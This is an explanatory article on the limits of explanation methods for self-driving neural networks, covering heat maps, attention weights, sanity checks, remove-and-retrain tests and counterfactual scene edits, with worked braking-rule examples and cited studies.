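# The limits of explanation methods for self-driving neural networks, and how regulators, engineers and businesses should weigh them

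## What would it mean to explain a self-driving network?

A self-driving car turns what its cameras and other sensors record into steering, acceleration and braking. In a growing number of cars, a neural network does most of this. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters, which a training program sets by working through examples of driving. Engineers do not write rules such as "slow for pedestrians near the kerb", so they may be unable to explain why a network that drives well braked at a particular corner. Explainable AI is the branch of research that tries to provide such explanations. For driving, its methods range from heat maps, which mark the parts of the camera picture that supposedly mattered most, to written reasons that a model produces alongside its planned path.

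In a hypothetical example, a self-driving car approaches a green light at a city junction. A pedestrian stands at the kerb, a parked van hides part of the pavement behind her, and the car slows from 50 to 30 km/h. How anyone could find out why it slowed depends a good deal on how the manufacturer built the system.

### Three kinds of driving system

In a modular system, separate programs do separate jobs. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) lists the usual stages: perception (what is around the car), localisation (where the car is), planning (where it should go) and control (carrying out the plan). Many systems also predict what other road users will do. In the scene, the perception program might report a pedestrian twelve metres ahead, the prediction program might put the chance of her stepping out at 20 per cent, and the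 planner might have a rule to slow the car whenever that chance exceeds 10 per cent. An engineer can later read all of these numbers in the log.

Modular cars won the races that DARPA, the US defence research agency, held in the 2000s. Stanley completed a 142-mile desert course in 2005, and Boss won a 97 km urban race two years later, according to *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems*, a survey of explanation methods by Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues (2021). They write that researchers moved away from modular designs because engineers pick the intermediate results by hand, with no proof that those are the best ones for driving, and because a mistake in one module spreads to the next. Modular cars are also only partly readable, since the perception program is now usually a neural network itself. The log records that it reported a pedestrian, but not what in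 the picture made it do so.

An end-to-end model is a single trained network that turns sensor data into a path or driving commands, with no hand-defined steps between. Tesla switched to this design from one built of modules. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company had used modules because they were "so much easier to debug", and dropped them because human values proved hard to write as code (Understanding AI, *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*). He also said, as Teslarati reported, that the training signal runs from the controls all the way back to the sensor inputs. The network can therefore form whatever intermediate results help it drive, and those results need not mean anything to a person.

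A driving vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in camera images, writes text about the scene and outputs a planned path. *DriveAction* (2025) describes an intermediate stage, in which a language model ran alongside an end-to-end network and gave it occasional driving suggestions. *ExploreVLA* (2026) traces the development from DriveGPT-4, which described road scenes without controlling the car, to Alpamayo-R1, which links a written chain of causes to its predicted path. Such a model might write "slow down, pedestrian may step out" and then brake, but it would take an experiment to find out whether the sentence influenced the braking.

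The cars on the road in 2026 do not fit neatly into these types. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses a mixture. It provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 15 US cities, according to a Chinese trade report, 虎嗅网's *Robotaxi，光会“开车”还不够* (2026). Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose parts exchange both learned codes that no person can read and readable items such as objects and road elements. A separate layer checks each path before the car follows it. Waymo argues in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that a pure end-to-end design risks "black box failures", which is a fair engineering point but also a criticism of a competitor.

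Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles than Waymo's in Austin during one week of October 2026 (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*), though Waymo still drives about seven times as many miles a week nationally. In China, XPENG began the full rollout of its second-generation VLA (vision-language-action) system in September (Gasgoo, 2026, *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup*). It has been testing the system in Germany, the Netherlands and France since July (凤凰网, 2026, *小鹏披露第二代VLA进展*). A system described as a VLA does not necessarily generate any text before the car acts.

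### Why the weights do not answer the question

The commonest way to train a deep driving model (any network that outputs a path or commands) has been behaviour cloning, which means imitation of human drivers. Engineers record many moments of human driving. For each moment *i* they keep the sensor data xᵢ and the action aᵢ that the driver took. The network f, with weights w, proposes its own action for the same data, and a loss function L measures how far the proposal lies from the human's. Training then looks for the weights that

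minimise Σᵢ L( f(xᵢ; w), aᵢ ).

The driver's reason appears nowhere in this formula. Suppose that in the recordings, when a van is beside a crossing, a pedestrian is usually there too and the driver usually slows. A network that slows for vans then scores about as well as one that slows for people, and the two behave differently only when a pedestrian stands there without a van. Zablocki and colleagues call such a shortcut a spurious correlation, and they restrict their survey to networks that learn by imitation. Waymo, whose driverless miles now far exceed its human-driven ones, also uses reinforcement learning, in which the model earns rewards and penalties in simulation. A reward for a safe and smooth trip does not include the reasons for driving that way either.

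After training, anyone with access to the network's file can print the exact value of every weight and repeat the calculation that made the car slow, but hardly anyone could use the printout. No single weight stands for "pedestrian". The same weights take part in the response to every scene, and because the function is highly non-linear, the effect of changing one weight depends on the others and on the camera image. Zablocki and colleagues grant that an expert can understand the broad structure of such a model, but the learned values remain unexplained. Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, attribute the difficulty to the size of these systems and their high level of abstraction. An explanation has to leave out most of the calculation, so a person or an algorithm has to choose what to keep.

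### Perception, reasoning and decision

"Why did the car slow down?" has at least three good answers in this scene. The car detected a person at the kerb. It treated her as likely to step out, perhaps because the van hid whoever might be behind her. It selected 30 km/h when it could have stopped or moved over. Zablocki and colleagues call these levels perception, reasoning and decision. In a modular system, each level has its own program and its own log entry. An end-to-end network does all three at once, and Zablocki and colleagues observe that it is often unclear which of the three an explanation method for such a network is supposed to explain.

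A bright patch over the pedestrian on a heat map fits at least three kinds of network equally well. One recognised a person and classified her as a risk. Another recognised her, classified her as harmless and slowed for the van. A third never detected a person and used the upright shape as a cue that a crossing was near. If these networks needed repair, an engineer would have to repair each one differently.

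### What an explanation has to answer

The most useful definition comes from *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), a collaboration between lawyers and computer scientists. It defines an explanation as a description, in terms a person can interpret, of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. According to the paper, a useful explanation should let an observer judge how far a given input influenced the output, which means answering at least one of three questions.

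*What were the main factors in the decision?* For the slowing car, an answer might rank the pedestrian first, the van second and the green light a distant third.

*Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?* An engineer can test this by removing only the pedestrian and checking whether the car still slows. The result can disagree with the ranking of factors. If the network would have slowed for either the pedestrian or the van alone, both were main factors, but removing just one of them changes nothing. An engineer who tested one object at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

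*Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions?* Suppose the same car passed the same junction the day before, with the light green and a pedestrian in the same place, but kept to 50 km/h. Perhaps the van was missing that day, or the sun was low. A passenger may find the inconsistency more worrying than either decision alone.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues were optimistic that AI systems could meet this standard, though doing so might sometimes take considerable resources, and they thought the law should, for now, require roughly the same of AI as of people. The standard is harder to meet in driving. An analyst can change the income entered into a bank's model and run it again, but a camera image has no single input for "pedestrian". A pedestrian appears as thousands of pixels that change with every frame, and removing her from the image means making up the pavement behind her. Zablocki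 and colleagues name this kind of input as one of the main obstacles to applying general explanation methods to driving.

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a model after training. A design-time explanation is one that engineers built the model to produce, such as a score for "pedestrian near kerb" or a stated reason. A local explanation covers one decision, here the slowing at this junction, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves in general. One of the main arguments for explanations, made by Zablocki and colleagues, is that they serve as a fallback because nobody can test a car in every possible situation. Engineers need global explanations for the untested situations, since a local explanation concerns a situation that has already come up. Zablocki and colleagues found very little work on global explanations of driving models.

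Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. "It slowed for the pedestrian" would convince almost every passenger, but it is false if the network was responding to the van. An explanation that sounds absurd, such as "It slowed because of a shadow on the asphalt", could be faithful. People can judge plausibility, but not faithfulness, by looking at an explanation, so a method that researchers tune on human ratings may become more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

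Completeness is how much of the model's behaviour an explanation covers. Zablocki and colleagues use the word somewhat inconsistently. Their diagram of terms defines it as exhaustive coverage, while their text, following earlier work, treats it as accuracy about the model's inner workings, which is closer to faithfulness. An explanation can be faithful but incomplete. For example, "The pedestrian contributed" may be true but omit a van that had most of the influence on the model's decision.

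### Who wants to know

Not every slowdown needs an explanation, because explanations take time and effort. Doshi-Velez and colleagues find that society generally demands one only when the decision affected someone else, knowing about an error would be useful, and there is reason to suspect an error. A car that slows near a pedestrian gives little reason to suspect one. Their example of a car that does is an autonomous vehicle that suddenly veers off a clear road, where a single observation is enough to infer that something went wrong.

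Those who do ask want different things. Zablocki and colleagues sort them as follows.

| Who | Why | What kind of explanation | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End users, citizens | Trust; managing the situation | Design-time, post-hoc or persuasive | Before or after |
| Designers, certification bodies | Debugging; finding limitations; improving later versions; teaching people to drive better | Results broken down by type of situation; rare cases; design-time or post-hoc | Before or after |
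| Courts, regulators, insurers | Liability; accountability | Exhaustive, precise and complete; post-hoc; training and validation data | After |

When a self-driving car slows near a parked van at a junction, different people want different explanations. The passenger wants a few words, preferably before the car brakes. The engineer wants to know whether the car slows at every parked van. If a driver behind runs into the car, a court might want the logs and perhaps the training data, and its experts could spend weeks on them. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) uses nearly the same grouping: end users, technical groups, and regulators together with insurers.

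The word "persuasive" in the top row is awkward because Zablocki and colleagues warn elsewhere that persuasive explanations can satisfy people without being faithful. The bottom row lists regulators only after the event, but a regulator who must approve a vehicle type needs evidence before anyone buys the car. The table also leaves out businesses other than insurers, such as a fleet operator deciding whose system to buy.

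One of the survey's stated aims is for legal and regulatory bodies, engineers, and technical and business stakeholders to learn about explanation methods and "approach them with caution", given their limitations. Valeo, a French car-parts supplier that sells driver-assistance technology, paid for the work, and all four authors list its research lab, Valeo.ai, as an affiliation. A supplier has no obvious motive to talk down explanations of its own products, so the funding does little to discredit the warning. The funding may matter more to the survey's praise for counterfactual explanations (small changes to a scene that would have changed the decision), which is based partly on a company being able to provide them without disclosing its model or data.

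The survey's scope is a bigger limitation. Kuznietsov and colleagues object that it covers only vision-based methods for end-to-end systems and so omits methods for the perception and planning parts of a modular car. It also predates driving VLAs. At the time, engineers typically used a separate captioning network to explain driving in words, and they trained it after the driving model was finished.

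## Do heat maps show what made the car steer?

People can take in a heat map, also called a saliency map, at a glance, so Zablocki and colleagues see these maps as good candidates to show ordinary car users, as long as they reflect what the model really does.

Researchers make heat maps in three main ways. They trace the output back through the network, they hide parts of the image and record what changes, or they fit a simple equation that imitates the network for scenes close to the one in question. A very small braking rule is enough to show how differently these behave:

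braking = min(1, red light + stopped car ahead)

Each of the two inputs is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and a result of 1 means full braking. When both are present, either would have caused full braking by itself, so a good answer to "why did the car brake?" has to mention both.

### Tracing the output back

The simplest tracing method uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if one input changed by a tiny amount. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every pixel. In the braking rule, the two inputs add up to 2, above the cap of 1, so a tiny change to either doesn't change the output. Because of this problem, called saturation, both gradients are zero and the heat map is blank even though the car is braking as hard as it can.

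Grad-CAM applies the gradient further inside the network. A convolutional network scans an image with many small filters, and each filter produces a coarse picture, called a feature map, of where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the output at every position in the last convolutional layer's feature maps, then averages the gradients within each map to get that map's weight. It adds the weighted maps together and enlarges the result to the size of the image. If the red light and the stopped car were two such feature maps, both weights would be zero and the heat map would be blank too.

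Steering is also difficult to explain with Grad-CAM, because one number, the angle, has to reflect everything the network took into account. Zablocki and colleagues describe a workaround by Sauer and others, who trained a network in a driving simulator to output intermediate quantities such as "red light" and "hazard stop", each of which gets its own map.

Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by comparing the scene with a baseline, meaning an input in which the features are absent. It moves from the baseline to the real input in small steps and averages the gradients on the way:

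score of input i = (xᵢ − baselineᵢ) × average of ∂output/∂xᵢ along the path

On the path that starts from an empty road, the braking rule responds to both inputs for the first half, where their sum is below 1, and to neither after that, so each input scores ½. DeepLIFT, the method in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), also compares the input with a reference and works where the gradient is zero. That paper left open how to choose a good reference. The choice is awkward for driving because a black image is easy to make but is a poor substitute for an empty road.

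VisualBackProp skips gradients altogether. Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, developed it at the chipmaker NVIDIA as a debugging tool for networks that steer cars. It works on the activations, which are the values that the network's units produce for a given image:

1. Average all the feature maps in each convolutional layer, which leaves one picture per layer.
2. Enlarge the picture from the deepest layer to the size of the one before it.
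3. Multiply the two pictures point by point, so that only places active in both stay bright.
4. Repeat until the picture is as large as the camera image.

VisualBackProp uses the deep layers to find relevant regions and the shallow layers to sharpen them. It takes less computation than running the network once, so it can work live in a moving car. For the braking rule, it would highlight both causes, since both are active. But it would also highlight a billboard that strongly activated some filter, even if later layers multiplied that filter's output by zero.

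The paper defines a pixel's true contribution as a sum over every path from that pixel to the last convolutional layer, where each path's value is the product of its connection weights, with a correction for thresholds. VisualBackProp computes a similar sum using activations in place of the weights. This makes it fast, but it leaves out the weights, which determine what the network does with a pattern once it has found it.

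### Masking regions and fitting a simple model

Masking methods cover a region of the image with black, grey or blur, run the network again and record how much the output changes. They measure an actual change in output and don't need access to the network's weights. But with the braking rule, masking one input at a time gives both inputs a score of zero, because the other input keeps braking at 1. Masking both takes braking from 1 to 0. An engineer could also test pairs, but an image divided into 200 regions has 19,900 pairs, and larger groups may need testing too.

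A grey rectangle in the middle of a road is also unlike anything in the training data. If covering a pedestrian with one changes the steering, the network may have responded to the pedestrian's absence or to the rectangle itself. Realistic scene editing, covered in the next section, is meant to avoid this problem.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many masked copies of an image, each with a different random set of patches hidden. It runs the network on all of them and fits a simple model, usually a linear equation, that predicts the output from which patches are visible. Copies that resemble the original count for more, and the coefficients become the heat map. For the braking rule there are only four possible copies. If all four count equally, the best-fitting equation is

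braking ≈ 0.25 + 0.5 × red light + 0.5 × stopped car

This gives each cause a score of 0.5. It also predicts braking of 1.25 for the scene it is supposed to explain, a value the real rule can never produce. If the user gives the empty-road copy less weight because it resembles the original least, both scores shrink towards zero. The scores therefore depend heavily on the user's settings.

SHAP, which Zablocki and colleagues describe as a more consistent generalisation of LIME, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. It adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes. If the red light is added first, it gets all the credit for braking and the stopped car gets none. The reverse happens when the car is added first, so each averages 0.5. An image has too many patches to try every order, so practical versions use a sample.

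| Method | Red light | Stopped car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Masking one input at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, from an empty road | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME, all copies weighted equally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SHAP | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All of these numbers are correct. The zeros measure the effect of small or single changes, and the halves are shares of credit. Removing the red light would not change the braking at all, so it would be wrong to read 0.5 as meaning that braking would halve. The methods also disagree on real images, and Zablocki and colleagues point out that it is not obvious which map is right. An engineer who chooses a method is also choosing which question it answers, and may not notice.

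### PilotNet

The best-known early test on a car used PilotNet, an NVIDIA network with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which every unit connects to every unit of the layer before. It learned from camera images paired with a human driver's steering, and its output was the inverse of the turning radius. (By 2020 it produced a whole trajectory, according to *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), which still called it a research system.)

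Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network … Steers a Car*, applied VisualBackProp to PilotNet. The heat maps highlighted lane lines, the lower edges of other cars and, on a road without markings, the cars parked along the side. They did not highlight a nearly horizontal crosswalk line. One map highlighted a half-hidden construction vehicle of a type that, as far as the team knew, had never appeared in the training data.

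These are sensible things to steer by, but that only makes the maps plausible. To test them, the team selected all pixels above a brightness threshold in the heat map, added a 30-pixel margin, and shifted that part of the image sideways while keeping the rest still. Then they shifted the rest and kept the selected part still. Across 200 images, the median change in steering was nearly as large when the selected part moved as when the entire image moved. Moving only the background had a much smaller effect.

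This is real evidence of faithfulness, and better evidence than many later heat maps have had, but the test is easier to pass than it looks. Any network that keeps to its lane has to respond when the lane lines move, so any map that marks lane lines should do well, even one made by an edge detector. The team did not report a comparison with such a map. They chose the 30-pixel margin by experiment, and a wide margin makes the test easier to pass because more of the scene counts as salient. The test also moved all the salient regions together, so it supports the map as a whole but does not show whether the construction vehicle affected the steering.

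Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, found a use for the same maps that does not depend on a person interpreting them. They trained their own PilotNet on 54,000 images, then trained a second network to predict the first one's steering error. One version of the second network received VisualBackProp maps and another received the camera images. They counted an error above five degrees as a failure and measured what share of failures each version caught:

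| Steering wheel angle | Caught from heat maps | Caught from camera images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30–60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60–90° | 68% | 68% |

On gentle curves, the second network caught more than twice as many errors with the heat maps as with the raw images. This counts in the method's favour, because the maps evidently contained information about errors that the network could not extract as well from the raw images. Mohseni and colleagues call the results preliminary, and they give no false-alarm rate. Without one, the catch rate is hard to judge, because a system that raised the alarm on every frame would catch 100% of errors. A map can also help predict errors without faithfully showing what made PilotNet steer. If the map changes in a regular way whenever PilotNet is about to go wrong, the second network can learn to detect that change, whatever caused it.

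### Attention weights

Some networks have an attention mechanism, which gives each location in the image a weight and multiplies the information from that location by its weight. The weights add up to 1. Researchers can display them as a heat map without a separate explanation method, but the map may not show which parts of the image the network used.

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, tested that interpretation on driving. Their network divided each frame into a grid of 10 by 20 locations, gave each location a weight, and used the weighted grid to predict the steering. This weighting, called attention, reduced accuracy little or not at all. On highway and city video from Comma.ai, the average error was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees, compared with 2.54 for a similar network without attention.

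Kim and Canny then grouped the bright areas of each attention map into blobs, blacked out the blobs one at a time and measured whether the steering prediction got worse. Blacking out 62% of the blobs in the Comma.ai video, and 58% in a second set of highway video, made no real difference. They called these blobs spurious and removed them from the map. They explain convincingly that there are so many because attention has to pick out anything that might matter, such as a bush where road signs often stand, before the rest of the network can determine that it is only a bush.

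The 60% figure needs care because the test blacked out one blob at a time. In the braking rule, that procedure would label both the red light and the stopped car spurious. The left and right lane lines could substitute for each other in the same way, so some of the discarded blobs may have been real causes. The cleaned-up maps are still more trustworthy than the raw ones because every blob left on them has passed an intervention test, although a black patch is a crude intervention.

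Three years later, *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) reported that adding ordinary attention to a driving model called ChauffeurNet produced "vague and verbose" maps that did not make the model easier to interpret.

Most of the theoretical argument about attention took place in language research. Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) found that attention weights in text models often correlated poorly with gradient-based scores, and that replacing them with very different weights could leave the prediction nearly unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, that a trained model would not produce weights swapped in by hand for one example at a time. They trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention, and found that the resulting weights were less useful to a simpler model than the original ones, so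 the original weights did contain information. They also argued that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what one wants from an explanation, since a model may have several reasonable accounts of one decision, and finding a second does not refute the first.

Both sides have a point, but the reply is of little help to a crash investigator, who wants to know what produced one particular output. An attention weight is weak evidence of that, because the network may multiply a large weight by information that later layers discard. Kim and Canny's model also had a memory that carried information over from earlier frames, which a map of the current frame cannot show. Newer planners are mostly transformers, which apply attention many times, so there is no single set of weights to display. In some, such as SparseDrive, the weights are not available at all, because the planner uses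 a fast form of attention that never exposes them.

### Randomising and retraining

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that some popular heat maps barely depend on the network they are supposed to explain. The researchers replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back toward the input. A network with only random weights has learned nothing, so its heat maps should look very different from the originals.

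Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient method that discards negative values as it works backward through the network, produced the same maps however much of the network was random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its scores became scrambled almost at once, but the outline of a bird stayed visible because the method multiplies its scores by the image's pixel values.

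In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they had memorised the wrong answers. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it. The researchers also compared such maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that uses no training, and the two looked very similar. This similarity matters even more in driving, because the lane lines, kerbs and car outlines that a viewer hopes to see highlighted are all edges.

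VisualBackProp, which was not among these methods, uses only PilotNet's convolutional layers and ignores the three layers between those and the steering. Filling those three layers with random numbers would ruin the steering but leave the heat map unchanged, so the map cannot help an engineer find a fault in them. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) notes the same omission and concludes that it is hard to say the map truly shows what contributed to the output. The pixel-shifting test is still evidence in the method's favour, but only for one well-trained network.

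*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that whether a method passes the weight test depends on the images. If each image contains one object, maps of a random network and a trained one may both highlight it, since there is little else to highlight. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed the test.

The outcome also depends on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) applied the weight test to three object detectors, the kind of network that finds cars and pedestrians in a modular system. The researchers scored by eye how much the maps changed. All four heat-map methods got 7 points on the newest detector, EfficientDet-D0, and 5 on an older one, SSD. On Faster R-CNN, Guided Backpropagation got 1 point and Integrated Gradients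 got 5.

Guided Backpropagation recovered on EfficientDet-D0 because that detector lacks the type of unit at which the method discards negative values, so the method turns back into the plain gradient. The study, which used 15 everyday photographs and its own scoring system, is too small to rank detectors for use in cars. But it suggests that a manufacturer cannot cite a method's good record on one network as evidence about another. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test to a newer kind of image classifier, a transformer designed to be interpretable, and its maps changed strongly, as they should. Passing the test rules out a map that ignores the weights, but a map can depend on the weights and still point to the wrong object.

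In a deletion test, which is more demanding, the tester removes the pixels that the map ranks highest and checks whether the network's performance collapses. As with the grey rectangle, performance might collapse merely because the damaged image looks strange. Hooker and colleagues addressed this problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) with the remove-and-retrain test, or ROAR, which removes the top-ranked pixels from all the images and then trains a new network on the damaged ones. If the new network does just as well, the missing pixels cannot have been essential to the task.

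Several well-known methods do badly on this test. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran it on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. For Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and DeepSHAP (a fast relative of SHAP), accuracy held up until 70% of the pixels were removed. Grad-CAM did much better, but perhaps just because its maps are smooth. When the researchers blurred the maps from their own method, that method's score rose to about the same level as Grad-CAM's. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) later confirmed that the test has a persistent bias towards blurry maps.

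ROAR has three other weaknesses that matter for driving. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that when inputs duplicate each other, the score may not fall until all the duplicates are removed. This is the same problem as with the braking rule. ROAR also tests a newly trained network instead of the original. If a car braked for a shadow, retraining can show whether shadows help to predict braking in general, but not whether that car's network used one. Finally, ROAR takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for every method at every level of removal, which is practical with tiny photographs but much less so with a planner that takes input from six cameras.

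Zablocki and colleagues, citing earlier research, report that people can also manipulate some heat maps to change which regions light up without changing the network's prediction.

### Heat maps for today's planners

PilotNet had one camera and one output number. The planners that researchers study now typically take in six camera views and produce a path several seconds long. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, built a masking method for three of them, UniAD, BridgeAD and GenAD. It cuts all six images into small regions and searches for the set S of regions that best explains the planned path, using two measurements:

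- sufficiency: how close the path stays to the original when the planner receives only S
- necessity: how far the path moves when the planner receives everything except S

The method adds regions one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves the combined score. To save time, it first ranks large groups of regions, then sorts the regions within each group.

Measuring both sufficiency and necessity largely solves the two-cause problem. In the braking rule, adding the red light to an empty set restores full braking, so sufficiency rises by 1. Once the stopped car is added too, removing the set stops the braking, so necessity rises by 1. If the two measurements are weighted equally, both causes get the full score, whereas masking one input at a time gave both zero.

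On deletion tests without retraining, the method clearly beat RISE, an older method that masks regions at random. For UniAD, its deletion score was 0.154, against 0.340 for RISE (lower is better). The comparison slightly favors the newer method because its search optimizes almost exactly what the deletion test measures.

Yang and colleagues then asked, much as Mohseni and colleagues had, whether the maps could predict failures. They reduced each map to three numbers that measured how concentrated it was across all the images together, within each camera's view, and between cameras. They reasoned that a planned path is fragile if it depends on one small patch of one camera's view. They tested this without driving a car, using 150 recorded scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and counted a collision when the planned path overlapped the recorded position of another object.

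When the researchers used the three numbers to compare a frame with a collision to one without, the collision frame ranked as riskier about 77% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and simple counts of how many objects were in view, and where, were right 55% to 64% of the time. The result was similar on held-out scenes. By flagging the 10% of frames that looked riskiest, the researchers caught 40% to 42% of the frames with the largest path errors, about four times as many as random flagging would catch, although most of the flags were false alarms.

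This is the best evidence so far that heat maps of modern planners contain something useful. They take between three and 21 minutes per frame, which is far too slow for a moving car, but an engineer could use them overnight to choose which recordings to inspect. The results still depend on how the maps are made. With RISE maps, the 77% fell to between 64% and 73%, and a different one of the three numbers became the best predictor for GenAD. An engineer would therefore have explained GenAD's risky frames differently depending on which set of maps they used.

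Planners also receive information that an image heat map can't show, such as the car's speed. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the usual error scores on nuScenes hardly change when the planner loses its view of the scene, because the car's own motion predicts so much of its path. A heat map still highlights pixels even when they hardly affect the planned path.

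Guo and colleagues, who work at a research institute of the carmaker Geely, tested the influence of objects instead of pixels. SparseDrive detects the vehicles and people around the car and then plans a path. They deleted the detected objects one at a time, reran only the planning stage and measured how far the path moved. A separate formula scored whether each object could physically affect the car, based on how soon the two might collide and on the position, speed and type reported by SparseDrive's detection stage. This method therefore cannot cover objects that SparseDrive failed to detect.

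Over 81 frames, objects that could matter moved SparseDrive's path 9.5 times as much on average as objects that could not, which is reassuring. But in a typical frame, the most influential irrelevant object moved the path about as much as the average relevant one (0.048 against 0.046, as a share of the path). Guo and colleagues call this reliance on irrelevant objects "occasionally severe". The comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because it sets the highest of many scores in each frame against an average.

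Their other experiment bears more directly on heat maps. They wrote an artificial planner with built-in bad habits, such as braking for mailboxes, so they knew the right answers in advance. Flagging everything that strongly influenced the plan caught 92% of the bad habits, but only 34% of the flags were correct, because legitimate reasons to brake, such as a car ahead, also have a strong influence. Even a perfectly faithful map of influence can show only that the network used the mailbox, and someone who understands driving still has to decide whether it should have.

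Adding the physics formula raised the share of correct flags to 95%, but the formula assumes in advance which objects should matter. The van in the earlier example is stationary and outside the car's lane, so the formula would score it close to zero. If the planner slowed because the van might be hiding a pedestrian, as a careful driver would, the audit could flag that response as a fault.

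## Can changing the scene reveal the cause of a decision?

A heat map can mark a traffic light as important, but it does not show whether the light's colour, position or mere presence mattered. A counterfactual explanation is more specific because it identifies a small, realistic change to the scene that would have changed the model's decision. For example, if the light had been green, the car would have kept going.

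*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations for people affected by automated decisions, with European data protection law in mind. In its example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. The applicant learns what would have to change without the bank revealing its model.

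The search for a counterfactual is like training turned around. Training keeps the data fixed and adjusts the weights, whereas the search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input. For an original input x, a model f and a different output y′, it looks for the new input x′ that

minimises λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term measures how far the model's output is from y′, and d measures how far the new input is from the original. The number λ sets the balance between them, and the search keeps raising it until the output is close enough to y′.

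Wachter and colleagues tried this on a small network that predicted law students' grades from their race, entrance exam score and earlier grade average. Race was coded as 0 or 1, but the search produced values for it such as 2.02 and −0.65. The search also tended to change the grade average, only because grades run over a smaller range than exam scores. When the researchers rescaled the inputs to correct for this, nearly all the changes were to the exam score. Changing d had changed the explanations, even though the network and the students were the same.

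Zablocki and colleagues set three requirements for a counterfactual: the model must switch to the other decision, the change to the input must be as small as possible, and the new input must be one that could plausibly appear in the real data. The third requirement is the hardest to meet with camera images.

### Why a plain search finds noise

An image of 512 by 256 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, contains 393,216 numbers. Suppose, for simplicity, that a network multiplies each number by a weight, that the weights average 0.001 in size, and that the network uses the total to choose between "stop" and "go". A search for a change that favours "go" could recolour the traffic light. If the light covers 300 pixels and every value in them changes by its full range, the total moves by 0.9. The search could instead nudge every number in the image by 1/255 of its range, in whichever direction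 favours "go". Nobody would see the difference, but the total would move by about 1.5. The nudged image is also about twelve times closer to the original than the recoloured one, measured by straight-line distance.

Real networks are not simple sums, but the same thing happens to them. Security researchers call such noise an adversarial perturbation and use it to fool image classifiers. Wachter and colleagues call it "a counterfactual by a different name", and they thought counterfactuals for images needed more research before anyone could rely on them. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, agree that adversarial perturbations and counterfactuals are formally equivalent and argue that the difference lies in what the changes mean to people. The noise is faithful in a narrow sense, since adding it does flip the decision, but an engineer learns nothing from it about lights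 or pedestrians.

### Searching among realistic scenes

The usual remedy is a generator, a network trained to turn a short list of numbers, called a code, into a realistic image. The search changes the code instead of the pixels, so it can only reach images the generator can produce.

*STEEX*, by Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, searches for changes to a street scene that would switch a driving network's decision. One network first labels every pixel with a category, such as road, car, traffic light or building. Another gives each category a code for its appearance. The search then adjusts these codes until the redrawn image gets the other decision, with a penalty on the squared distance from the original codes. Because the layout stays fixed, the search can turn a traffic light green but can't move a car.

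In one scene where the model had chosen "stop", the search turned the traffic light green and switched off the brake lights of the car ahead. When the researchers repeated the search but let it alter only the traffic light, the model switched to "move forward" even though a stopped car still blocked the road. In other scenes, green or red gleams on building fronts were enough to flip the decision. An engineer would want to know about both faults, and a heat map with a bright patch over the traffic light would not have revealed the first.

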